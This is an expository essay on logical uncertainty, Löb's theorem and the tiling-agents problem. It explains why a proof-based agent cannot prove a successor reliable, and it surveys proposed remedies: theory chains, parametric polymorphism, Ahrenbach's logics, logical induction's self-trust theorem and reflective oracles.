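| That the formulas agree, but not the digit | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | The digit |
| The digit | 0 bits | 0 bits | A constant |

The machines and their programs are the same in all three rows, but a shared concept appears when the reasoner proves one theorem and disappears when it finishes a calculation. The definitions of mediation and redundancy don't determine which row a given reasoner should be in.

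Two agents can easily be in different rows. Suppose Alice has the uniform distribution and Bob has computed the digit in a second on a laptop. Alice assigns a probability of one tenth to both machines printing a 1, and Bob assigns it a probability of one. They disagree about the observables, so the translation theorem does not apply to them. Its conclusion also fails in Alice's model, because Bob's latent is a constant, and knowing a constant leaves her with all 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the digit. If Bob tells her the answer, they will agree again but share only a constant. The repair therefore helps only while neither agent has done the calculation, and a successor will often have done it.

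### The cost of finding an answer

Better probabilities would not help with ignorance that comes from the difficulty of a calculation, like Bob's when he had only the product of Alice's two primes. Suppose a machine picks two 1,024-bit primes at random and publishes their 2,048-bit product $N$. How uncertain is an observer about the smaller factor, $p$?

Yuan mentions the rule that about one in $\ln n$ of the numbers near $n$ is prime. For numbers of this size, that is about one in 710, which leaves more than $2^{1013}$ primes to choose from. Before the machine publishes $N$, the smaller factor has an entropy of about 1,013 bits. Logical omniscience does not reduce this figure, because the primes came from a random source, like the roll of a die. Once $N$ is public, the entropy falls to zero:

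$$H(p \mid N) = 0,$$

because $N$ has only one smaller prime factor. The mutual information between $p$ and $N$ is the full 1,013 bits, as if the machine had published $p$ itself. A real observer is no better placed than Bob was, although a single division is enough to check a proposed factor.

The pi example was difficult because a fact with only one possible value has no obvious probability distribution. Here the random draw supplies a valid distribution, and spreading the probability over many candidates for $p$ after seeing $N$ would contradict it. But conditional entropy does not measure the computation needed to get from $N$ to $p$, so it is zero both for a digit of pi that a laptop can compute in a second and for a factor that nobody can find. Researchers have proposed other definitions of information for reasoners with limited computing power.

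### Does abstraction need logical uncertainty?

One could reply that this hardly matters, because useful abstractions are seldom about digits of pi. Wentworth made roughly this reply in 2020, in the comments on his essay *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. The essay considers two copies of one program that face the same decision, and asks when an observer may ignore a program's inner workings and describe it as an agent that maximizes something. Wentworth hoped to keep logical uncertainty out of the subject "until much later", but a commenter doubted that he could.

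Wentworth answered that he had spent months looking at real uses of abstraction, and that most resembled statistical mechanics, which describes a gas by its temperature instead of its molecules. In these cases, someone has a summary of a system but lacks the details. "There's a tree over there" leaves out the species, the size and the angle of every branch, and a street map omits the potholes. Wentworth's example was running a Python script without knowing what the transistors in his computer would do. He allowed that this might be logical uncertainty for some people, but he did not know the chip's architecture, so for him it was ordinary missing information.

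The commenter replied that people also discard details they know. We may describe a person as an agent pursuing goals even when we know facts that contradict the description. Using this description is like statistical mechanics if we never had those facts, and we could call it logical uncertainty if we had them and set them aside. The model and its benefits for planning are the same either way. The commenter admitted that "throwing away information" is an odd description in Shannon's terms, because the cruder model may give sharper probabilities than the best one.

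The machines illustrate the commenter's idea and its limits. A reasoner who knows that the position is one million can forget this and remember only that both machines print the same digit of pi, from somewhere in the first million places. This gives the case of the randomly chosen position, where the probabilities are coherent and the digit is a natural latent with 3.32 bits of entropy. Deliberate forgetting can therefore imitate logical uncertainty without breaking any rules. But the reasoner has to choose what to forget, and a different choice can give different probabilities. It also has to recall the position before it can calculate the digit, and then the entropy is zero again.

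Wentworth's final reply in the exchange was that there is never any contradictory information to discard. Each abstraction comes with a set of questions for which it gives the same answers as the detailed model, and it is valid only for those. By this standard, the uniform distribution is valid for the question of whether the two machines will print the same digit, but not for whether the digit is a 1, because it gives 10% where the detailed model gives 100%. This position is consistent, but only because it excludes the question that a logically uncertain reasoner wants to ask. Wentworth's evidence about trees and street maps shows that much of abstraction does not require answering that question, but it does not help the waterworks program predict what its successor's code will do.

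The complaint that abstraction theory offers "no handle" on logical uncertainty is correct in its mildest sense, which is that the theory does not address the question. Entropy measures the uncertainty of someone who knows every consequence of their beliefs, and for that person zero is the right answer about both the digit and the factor. Zero would be wrong as a measure of a real reasoner's uncertainty, but Wentworth and Lorell do not use it that way. These examples also do not rule out an extension that works. Garber's theorem already gives coherent probabilities to a reasoner who is ignorant of some logical facts, and logical inductors, which are algorithms that improve their probabilities for mathematical sentences over time, do not need his small languages.

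## Why can an agent that relies on proof not trust an equal successor?

An agent that acts only on proofs needs no probability for the millionth digit of pi, because it either calculates the digit or leaves the question open. If the waterworks program works this way and its axioms are true, it will never open a valve by mistake. Yet Löb's theorem, published in 1955, prevents it from approving a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

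### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a consistent formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic. A computer can store any proof in $T$ as a number, so arithmetic can express "$T$ proves $\varphi$" as the claim that some number encodes a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$. Logicians write this claim as $\Box\varphi$.

The formula $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only if it also proves $\varphi$, even though every formula of this kind is true if $T$ is sound.

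The argument relies on three facts about provability, the derivability conditions:

1. Necessitation: if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and $T$ can reproduce any finite calculation.
2. Distribution: $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \to \chi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\chi)$. A proof of $\varphi \to \chi$ and a proof of $\varphi$ combine into a proof of $\chi$.
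3. Positive introspection: $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. This is necessitation, proved within $T$ itself.

Necessitation applies only to sentences that $T$ proves. It does not imply $\varphi \to \Box\varphi$, which is false whenever $\varphi$ is true but $T$ cannot prove it.

The argument also needs a statement that refers to itself. A program can print its own source code, and by a similar construction a statement of arithmetic can mention its own code number. For any $\varphi$, there is a statement $\psi$ for which $T$ proves

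$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi).$$

The sentence $\psi$ means "if $T$ proves this statement, then $\varphi$ is true". If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it also proves each of the following lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$ | Definition of $\psi$ |
| 2 | $\Box(\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi))$ | Necessitation, line 1 |
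| 3 | $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$ | Distribution, line 2 |
| 4 | $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$ | Distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$ | Positive introspection |
| 6 | $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ | The assumption |
| 8 | $\Box\psi \to \varphi$ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | $\psi$ | Line 8 and the definition of $\psi$ |
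| 10 | $\Box\psi$ | Necessitation, line 9 |
| 11 | $\varphi$ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for every $\varphi$, true or false, and show that a proof of $\psi$ would yield a proof of $\varphi$. Line 7 assumes that if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true, which lets us prove $\psi$ itself.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The statement that $T$ is consistent is "$T$ does not prove $0 = 1$", which is logically equivalent to $\Box(0 = 1) \to 0 = 1$. If $T$ proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove $0 = 1$. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

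Soundness implies consistency, so Gödel's theorem prevents $T$ from proving that all its theorems are true. Löb's theorem adds that, even for a single statement $P$, $T$ cannot prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" unless it can prove $P$. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners "modest", as Ahrenbach (2024) notes in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. They trust the particular beliefs they have proofs for without trusting their beliefs in general.

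Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each copy can read the other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it, so both will cooperate. This has the form $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and $T$ can prove it from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that both cooperate, and so they do. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited resources and found that this kind of cooperation depends little on how the opponent's program is written. The argument works in the game because the programs cooperate when they find the proof. The waterworks program can't use the same argument for a claim about water, because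 a proof that a valve is safe does not make it safe.

### The agent and its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models self-modification with an agent that has a goal $G$, such as keeping the water safe, and performs an action $b$ only after finding a proof in $T$ that $b$ achieves $G$. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it achieves $G$.

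Suppose the successor has the same goal, the same theory and the same rule for acting. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will perform an action $b$ only if

$$\Box(b \text{ achieves } G).$$

To approve the successor, the parent has to conclude that any action the successor performs really does achieve $G$. It therefore needs the following for every action $b$ that the successor might choose:

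$$\Box(b \text{ achieves } G) \to (b \text{ achieves } G).$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that this action achieves $G$, then it does" only if $T$ also proves that the action achieves $G$. If $T$ proved this implication for every action, it would prove that every action achieves $G$, including opening a valve that poisons the supply. So a parent with a sound theory cannot approve the successor this way, even though the successor would never do harm.

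The parent could avoid the problem if it knew which actions the successor would take, because it could look for a proof about each one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out because they want the parent's trust to be Vingean reflection. In their model, the parent may reason about "every action the successor might take" but may not work out in advance which one it will take.

The parent could also use the successor only to search for proofs, and check each one itself before acting on it. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the parent has the actual proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the parent can benefit from a faster reasoner this way, but it never hands over control.

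An engineer might argue that a self-modifying program is safe because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe. This argument works only if whatever the program proves is true. The engineer can assume this, as people often do, but the program cannot prove it about a successor that uses the same theory. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the subject, defines trust between agents that rely on proof as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true, so by that definition the program does not trust itself either.

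If the rule is relaxed so that a proof of a proof is enough, the agent will accept any action, including opening any valve. Suppose an action is "acceptable" if it achieves $G$, or if $T$ proves that it is acceptable. The parent would then accept whatever its successor had proved acceptable. But the definition also guarantees that any action $T$ proves acceptable is acceptable. This is the assumption in Löb's theorem, so $T$ proves that every action is acceptable.

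### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let $T(0)$ be Peano arithmetic, and let $T(1)$ be $T(0)$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T(0)$ proves is true. These axioms also cover statements with a variable, such as "action $b$ achieves $G$", so they apply to every action at once. $T(2)$ extends $T(1)$ in the same way, and so on. If Peano arithmetic is sound, so are all these theories.

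An agent that uses $T(3)$ can approve a successor that uses $T(2)$, because $T(3)$ proves that whatever $T(2)$ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses $T(1)$, which can approve one that uses $T(0)$. After these three replacements, the sequence has no lower theory left. The last agent could still approve a successor whose theory has a restricted form of induction, but that theory would be weaker still.

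Starting with a stronger theory allows more replacements, but still only finitely many. The theory $T(\omega)$ combines the axioms of $T(n)$ for every whole number $n$ and proves each of those theories sound. An agent that uses $T(\omega)$ can therefore choose a successor that uses $T(n)$, with $n$ as large as it likes. If it chooses a billion, its descendants have a billion replacements left. Theories indexed by larger infinite ordinals have the same limit, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

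The agents lose abilities along the way. For example, we can write the number 4 as $2^2$, replace every 2 with a 3 to get $3^3$, or 27, and subtract 1. We then write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 to get 41. The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches zero. Starting from 4, the number of steps has over 121 million digits. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, but $T(1)$ can. An agent that uses $T(1)$ can therefore prove that a program which calculates these sequences will finish for every starting number, while its successor, which uses only Peano arithmetic, cannot.

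A designer who expects only a few replacements might accept this, but it is much less acceptable for an agent meant to improve itself thousands of times, because each improvement in speed or hardware comes with a loss in mathematical ability.

### Longer chains and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions that let the chain continue without end. In the first, the agents use theories $T_0, T_1, T_2$ and so on, where each $T_n$ adds axioms to a common base theory $T$. These axioms state that if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets, then whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true.

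For any particular $n$, the agent can check the condition by a finite calculation, so it can approve a successor that uses $T_{n+1}$. Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, so they expect the check to succeed. But $T$ cannot prove that the condition holds for every $n$, and this keeps the theories from proving their own soundness. Proving the condition for every $n$ would amount to proving ZF consistent, and a base theory such as Peano arithmetic is too weak for that.

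The drawback is that $T_0$ proves a false theorem. It proves that if the condition held for every $n$, a contradiction would follow. It therefore also proves that the condition fails for some $n$, which means that ZF is inconsistent. This matters for an agent that acts on what it proves. A program that searches for a contradiction in ZF will presumably run forever, but an agent using $T_0$ can prove that the program will stop. If the agent's goal were to disinfect the water eventually, it could put off the job until the program stops, and so presumably never do it.

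In 2013, Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of *sound* theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the whole water system is a program with known code, and the successor proves that after it opens a valve, the water will never become unsafe. If this were false, the water would become unsafe at some particular step, and a finite calculation would show it. Any theory that includes basic arithmetic could reproduce that calculation, so the successor's theory would contradict itself. The successor's claim is therefore true if its theory is consistent. The argument fails for a goal such as "the reservoir will eventually be full", because there is no deadline at which a finite calculation could show it to be false. Each theory in the sequence is also still weaker than the one before it.

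The other construction in the 2013 paper goes by the name *parametric polymorphism*, and it allows parent and successor to use exactly the same theory. The theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number, but no axiom gives its value. If $\varphi(\kappa)$ is a statement that may mention $\kappa$, the theory has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \to \bigl(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\bigr).$$

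In other words, if $\kappa$ is positive, then whatever the theory proves about $\kappa$ is true of the number one below it.

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that the water will stay safe for at least $\kappa$ steps. The parent knows that its successor will follow this rule. If $\kappa$ is zero, the parent has nothing to prove. If $\kappa$ is positive, the parent can use the axiom to prove that its successor will keep the water safe for at least $\kappa - 1$ steps. The handover takes one step, and the parent can check that nothing goes wrong during it. The water therefore stays safe for at least $\kappa$ steps in total, so the parent may build the successor.

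Induction shows that the theory is consistent and that $\kappa$ can be any whole number. If $\kappa$ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition is never met. Suppose all the axioms hold when $\kappa$ is $n$. Then everything the theory proves is true when $\kappa$ is $n$. When $\kappa$ is $n + 1$, the number one below it is $n$, so everything the theory proves about $\kappa$ is true of that number. The new axioms state this, so they hold for $n + 1$ too. A proof that the water will stay safe for $\kappa$ steps therefore guarantees that it will stay safe for any whole number of steps, such as a thousand or a billion.

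As a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out, an agent never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can always build another agent like itself, so the chain doesn't break through some agent finding out that $\kappa$ has reached zero. But the construction works only for goals that one can restate as lasting for $\kappa$ steps. It is also hard to say what $\kappa$ would mean to an agent, since a person who trusts their own arithmetic doesn't do so on the condition that some unknown number is positive.

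In a 2013 paper on rational agency that responded to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, Weaver adds to arithmetic a notion of what is *assertible*, which obeys weaker rules than truth does. He does not assume that every statement either is or is not assertible. His kind of theory can verify its own soundness in the sense that whatever it proves is assertible. This is useful to an agent whose designers let it act on assertible statements, but it does not settle whether an assertible statement about a valve is true.

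### Trusting one's own proofs without proving them reliable

All these constructions assume that the agent must prove its successor reliable. One could object that this demand is unreasonable because no reasoner meets it. People rely on arithmetic without proving it sound, and a chess program follows its rules without establishing that they are the rules of chess. The soundness of a theory also depends on what its symbols refer to, which the theory itself does not determine. On this view, the waterworks program should assume, outside the formal system, that $T$ is sound. It would then accept any proof in $T$, whether it or its successor had found it.

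The objection is right that Löb's theorem does not make it irrational to rely on proofs, but the agent's background assumption that $T$ is sound does not solve the problem. If the agent does not use this assumption in its decisions, it still refuses to build the successor. If it does use the assumption, it is acting on a stronger theory, $T$ plus the claim that $T$ is sound. It can then approve a successor that acts on $T$ alone, but not one that shares its background assumption, so each successor must still rely on a weaker theory than its predecessor. Adding an axiom that the enlarged theory, including that axiom, is sound would be worse, because Löb's theorem would make the theory inconsistent.

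A designer could instead build the trust into the rule for acting. The agent would perform any action that it proves will achieve its goal. It could also build a successor without such a proof, as long as the successor provably follows the same rule, including this exemption. If $T$ is sound and building a successor does no harm in itself, every agent in the line will keep the water safe, and the line can continue forever. This seems to be the most practical version of the idea. The parts of the agent that search for proofs could improve without limit while the rule stayed fixed.

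However, the designer supplied this trust. The agent has no proof that the exemption serves its goal, and the exemption gives it no way to judge a successor that follows a different rule, even a better one. The exemption can also defeat a goal that requires some agent to act. If every agent satisfied the rule by building another, none would ever fill the reservoir.

### Changing the logic of belief

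Löb's proof uses the three derivability conditions and a self-referential statement. If an agent's beliefs violated one of the conditions, the proof would not apply to those beliefs. Ahrenbach develops this idea for *epistemic logic*, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The usual systems of epistemic logic were not designed for agents that can think about sentences such as "I do not believe this sentence", and he argues that a model of a human-like reasoner should allow for such sentences.

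In these systems, $K\varphi$ means that the agent knows $\varphi$, and $B\varphi$ means that it believes $\varphi$. The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has the axiom $K\varphi \to \varphi$, because nobody can know something false. It also implies positive introspection, $K\varphi \to KK\varphi$, so an agent that knows something knows that it does. All the conditions for Löb's theorem then hold, and Ahrenbach shows that the agent would have to know every statement, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief, KD45, replaces the truth axiom with the weaker requirement that an agent never believe a contradiction, but once self-reference is allowed, even this requirement forces the agent to believe one.

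Ahrenbach solves this by giving up positive introspection. In his logic, knowledge still implies truth and belief, and beliefs are still consistent. He adds an axiom under which an agent believes something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. He gives a small example in which all the axioms hold but Löb's theorem fails for belief.

We can still derive a contradiction in the part of the system about knowledge, by a simpler argument that does not use positive introspection. Let $\psi$ be the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", so that $\psi \leftrightarrow \neg K\psi$. If the agent knew $\psi$, then $\psi$ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know $\psi$. But that is what $\psi$ states, so we have proved $\psi$. By necessitation, which Ahrenbach keeps for knowledge, the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it does know $\psi$,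 which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. A logic that has self-reference, necessitation and the axiom that knowledge implies truth is therefore inconsistent even without positive introspection.

Montague's argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false. An agent with Ahrenbach's logic can believe that its beliefs are consistent, whereas a proof-based agent cannot prove that its own theorems are consistent. But nothing in the logic makes the agent believe that its beliefs are *true*, which it would need in order to rely on a successor's conclusions in general. The knowledge part of the logic does guarantee that whatever is known is true, but it becomes contradictory if self-reference is allowed.

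The waterworks program also cannot use this proposal as long as it acts on proofs. For provability in a theory like Peano arithmetic, positive introspection is a mathematical fact that follows from how proofs are checked, so a designer cannot choose to leave it out. Ahrenbach presents his logics as models of agents that deal with the outside world, as an alternative to models based on provability. He does not apply them to an agent that builds successors.

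### Agents that do not rely on proof

People don't decide what to do by searching for formal proofs, and neither did any AI system in use when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote their paper. They conceded that their model was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it by analogy with chess. Describing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power doesn't produce a chess program, but someone who can't do even that has little hope of writing one.

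They studied proof in particular because an agent that modifies itself many times cannot safely take an independent risk of disaster each time. If every modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the chance that at least one of a million modifications does so is about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems will not detect risks this small. A proof carries no comparable risk per modification, as long as its axioms are true and the computer runs correctly.

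Critics in the discussion of the announcement doubted that the model was relevant. One compared it to modeling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. The critic argued that with so many possible models, work on any one had only a tiny chance of applying to the systems people would eventually build. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model is worth having even if it is wrong, because it lets researchers state exactly which properties it lacks.

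Another criticism comes from software verification. Engineers already prove useful facts about complicated programs by examining what the code does, without any general claim that proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem would not stop a self-improving agent from doing the same if it restricted itself to successors whose behavior is easy to analyze. For example, the agent could divide all the states of the water system into a finite number of groups and check every possible transition between them.

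This works for a successor with a well-defined job, but it is much harder when the successor must design further successors by methods the parent does not understand. The parent cannot analyze the behavior of the thousandth generation in detail, so it needs a general reason to expect that each generation will choose the next one well. For an agent that accepts only proofs, the natural reason is that its descendants will also accept only proofs, but the obstacle arises when the agent relies on that reason. The criticism holds to the extent that useful successors can be simple enough to check.

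An agent could also give up certainty and judge its successor by probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but add that he did not show such reasoners would trust their successors.

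## Does self-trust become possible when probability replaces proof?

Probabilistic reasoners escape Löb's theorem, as Armstrong noticed, but self-reference causes trouble for them too. Suppose a reasoner's language can express statements about the reasoner's own probabilities. The construction that gave Löb his self-referential statement then gives a sentence $\varphi$ for which the reasoner can prove

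$$\varphi \leftrightarrow P(\varphi) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In words, $\varphi$ means "my probability for this sentence is below one half".

### A sentence about its own probability

The sentence $\varphi$ states that $P(\varphi)$ is below one half. Suppose the reasoner is coherent and knows the exact value of each of its probabilities. If $P(\varphi)$ is below one half, the reasoner is certain that $\varphi$ is true and must give it a probability of one, which is not below one half. If $P(\varphi)$ is one half or more, the reasoner is certain that $\varphi$ is false and must give it a probability of zero. Both cases end in contradiction, so no such reasoner exists.

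A small loss of precision is enough to avoid this. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed an approximate reflection principle. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\bigl(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}\bigr) = 1.$$

A reasoner that obeys this principle knows each of its probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. The paradoxical sentence $\varphi$ must then have a probability of exactly one half. If $P(\varphi)$ were lower, applying the principle with $b$ set to one half would make the reasoner certain of $\varphi$. If it were higher, setting $a$ to one half would make the reasoner certain that $\varphi$ is false. Neither argument applies at one half. The reasoner is sure that $P(\varphi)$ lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but thinks it equally likely to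 be below one half or not.

Christiano and his coauthors proved that a coherent distribution with this property exists. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it doesn't show how to calculate the distribution. No program could calculate it, because a coherent distribution is logically omniscient. The construction therefore allows self-reference but does not model logical uncertainty.

It also leaves out most of what the waterworks program needs. The reflection principle concerns whether a reasoner knows what it believes, but a reasoner can know its own beliefs perfectly and still be wrong about the water. Self-trust requires a link between the reasoner's later probabilities and the truth.

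### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that handles both self-reference and logical uncertainty. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence, like the ticket on the millionth digit of pi, is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of ten cents means a probability of 10%.

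The market opens once a day, while a slow process publishes theorems in the background. For example, by day $n$ it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner has to set prices for many other sentences before their proofs or refutations appear.

A trader is a strategy for profiting from mistakes in the prices by buying and selling shares each day. It is *efficient* if the time needed to compute its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The size of each order must also change continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses fifty cents.

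Garrabrant and his coauthors measure a trader's success by valuing its shares under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at fifty cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the theorem appears, and then makes fifty cents every day after that.

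Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a theorem states that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost twenty and thirty cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays five dollars for shares that are worth at least ten dollars, whichever sentence is true.

A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This is weaker than coherence. Selling ten-cent tickets on a digit of pi is incoherent, but traders can't exploit those prices if none of them can compute the digit in time.

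Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day the program combines the orders of a growing list of traders, limiting how much each may lose, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. These prices exist because each trader's orders change continuously with the price, so a trader who would buy at a low price and sell at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

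The criterion implies that if a quick program can write out an endless list of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the $n$th one approaches a dollar by day $n$, even if the proofs soon become far too long to find by then. Any lasting discount would let a trader who noticed the pattern profit forever. For digits of pi too remote for any trader to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents, provided the digits look random to every efficient trader. Earlier proposals had to assume this uniform distribution over digits, but here it results from the trading.

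A logical inductor also learns to rely on its axioms to a limited extent. It becomes confident that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction with a proof shorter than a million symbols, or than any other bound that a program can compute from the date. It becomes equally confident about consistent theories stronger than its own. It also learns to expect contradictions in inconsistent theories that a quick program can list, often long before they are found. But its probability that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of any length never approaches one, because a logical inductor never becomes certain about a question its axioms leave open.

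### Trusting tomorrow's prices

A program computes the prices, so a sentence of arithmetic can refer to them. The paradoxical sentence therefore has a version for each day $n$: "on day $n$, the price of this sentence will be below fifty cents". Garrabrant and his coauthors prove that the price of this sentence on day $n$ approaches fifty cents as $n$ grows. If fifty cents is replaced by any other threshold between zero and a dollar, the price approaches that threshold instead.

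"Logical Induction" illustrates this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you are to give this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and the claim looks false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability drops and the claim looks true. As ten o'clock approaches, your probability settles so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of 80% the scanner will show. The day after, anyone with enough computing power can look up the answer.

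A logical inductor's beliefs about its future prices are similarly sensible. Its price for a sentence today is approximately the price it expects on any given later day. If it expected the price to rise, traders would buy now and sell later. The self-trust theorem is a stronger result of this kind. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be sentences that a quick program can write out, let $p_n$ be a probability, and let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$. Then

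$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\bigr)\bigr] \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expected value according to the prices on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $\mathrm{Ind}$ is a gradual test of whether the later probability exceeds $p_n$. It is 0 up to $p_n$ and rises steadily to 1 as the probability climbs a further $\delta_n$. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Dividing both sides by the expected value on the right gives, very roughly,

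$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p.$$

Suppose a logical inductor currently assigns a 10% probability to a certain valve setting being harmless. If we condition on the inductor assigning more than 95% next month, its current probability rises to at least about 95%. This doesn't require predicting what the inductor will learn or whether its probability will go up or down, so it is a form of Vingean reflection. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proof from doing anything comparable.

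The gradual test keeps the theorem consistent with the paradoxical sentences. Take the sentence "on day $f(n)$, my probability for this sentence will be below one half". The sentence is false if the later probability is one half or more, so a reasoner that trusted every such probability would be making a mistake. A logical inductor avoids this mistake because it expects the later probability to be so close to one half that the gradual test, with the threshold at one half, gives a value near zero. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, and the theorem requires no trust. With the threshold at 0.49, the test gives a value near one, and the inductor's probability for the sentence is about one half, which is high enough to satisfy the inequality.

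A probabilistic version of the statement in Löb's argument would be "if my probability for this sentence today is at least 95%, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence is true exactly when its probability today is below 95%. It is therefore one of the paradoxical sentences, and the probability a logical inductor assigns to it approaches 95%. Löb's original statement, which is about proof, forced a theory that trusted itself to prove 0 = 1, but the logical inductor's probability for 0 = 1 still approaches 0.

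### What the self-trust theorem leaves out

All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the day the waterworks program hands over control. Garrabrant and his coauthors say the known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

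The rough version with a conditional probability also obscures a weakness. The shortfall in the exact inequality goes to zero, but the probability that the later self becomes confident might go to zero too. If an inductor assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to ever being 95% sure about the valve, then with an error of one in a million in the inequality, it might not trust that later judgment at all.

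The theorem is about beliefs, but a successor also acts. Consider the sentence "if the program opens valve seven, the water stays safe". In ordinary logic, this is true whenever the program leaves the valve shut. Its probability may therefore approach 1 just because the program never opens the valve, without anyone learning what the valve does. A reasoner can completely trust that probability as an estimate of whether the sentence is true and still have no reason to let anyone act on it.

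Finally, the later self in the theorem is the same algorithm with more time to think. Abram Demski, whose work on tiling builds on logical induction, wants to extend the idea to trust between different reasoners. In *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training program MATS, he proposes modeling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, to study when the first should trust the second.

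### Oracles that answer at random

Randomness is another way to avoid the paradox. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in 2015, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition. The programs can flip coins, so their outputs have probabilities. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, produces a given output with probability above a number $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

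Suppose a program is written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing A is above one half, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print B, so the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints A with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this program's query this way.

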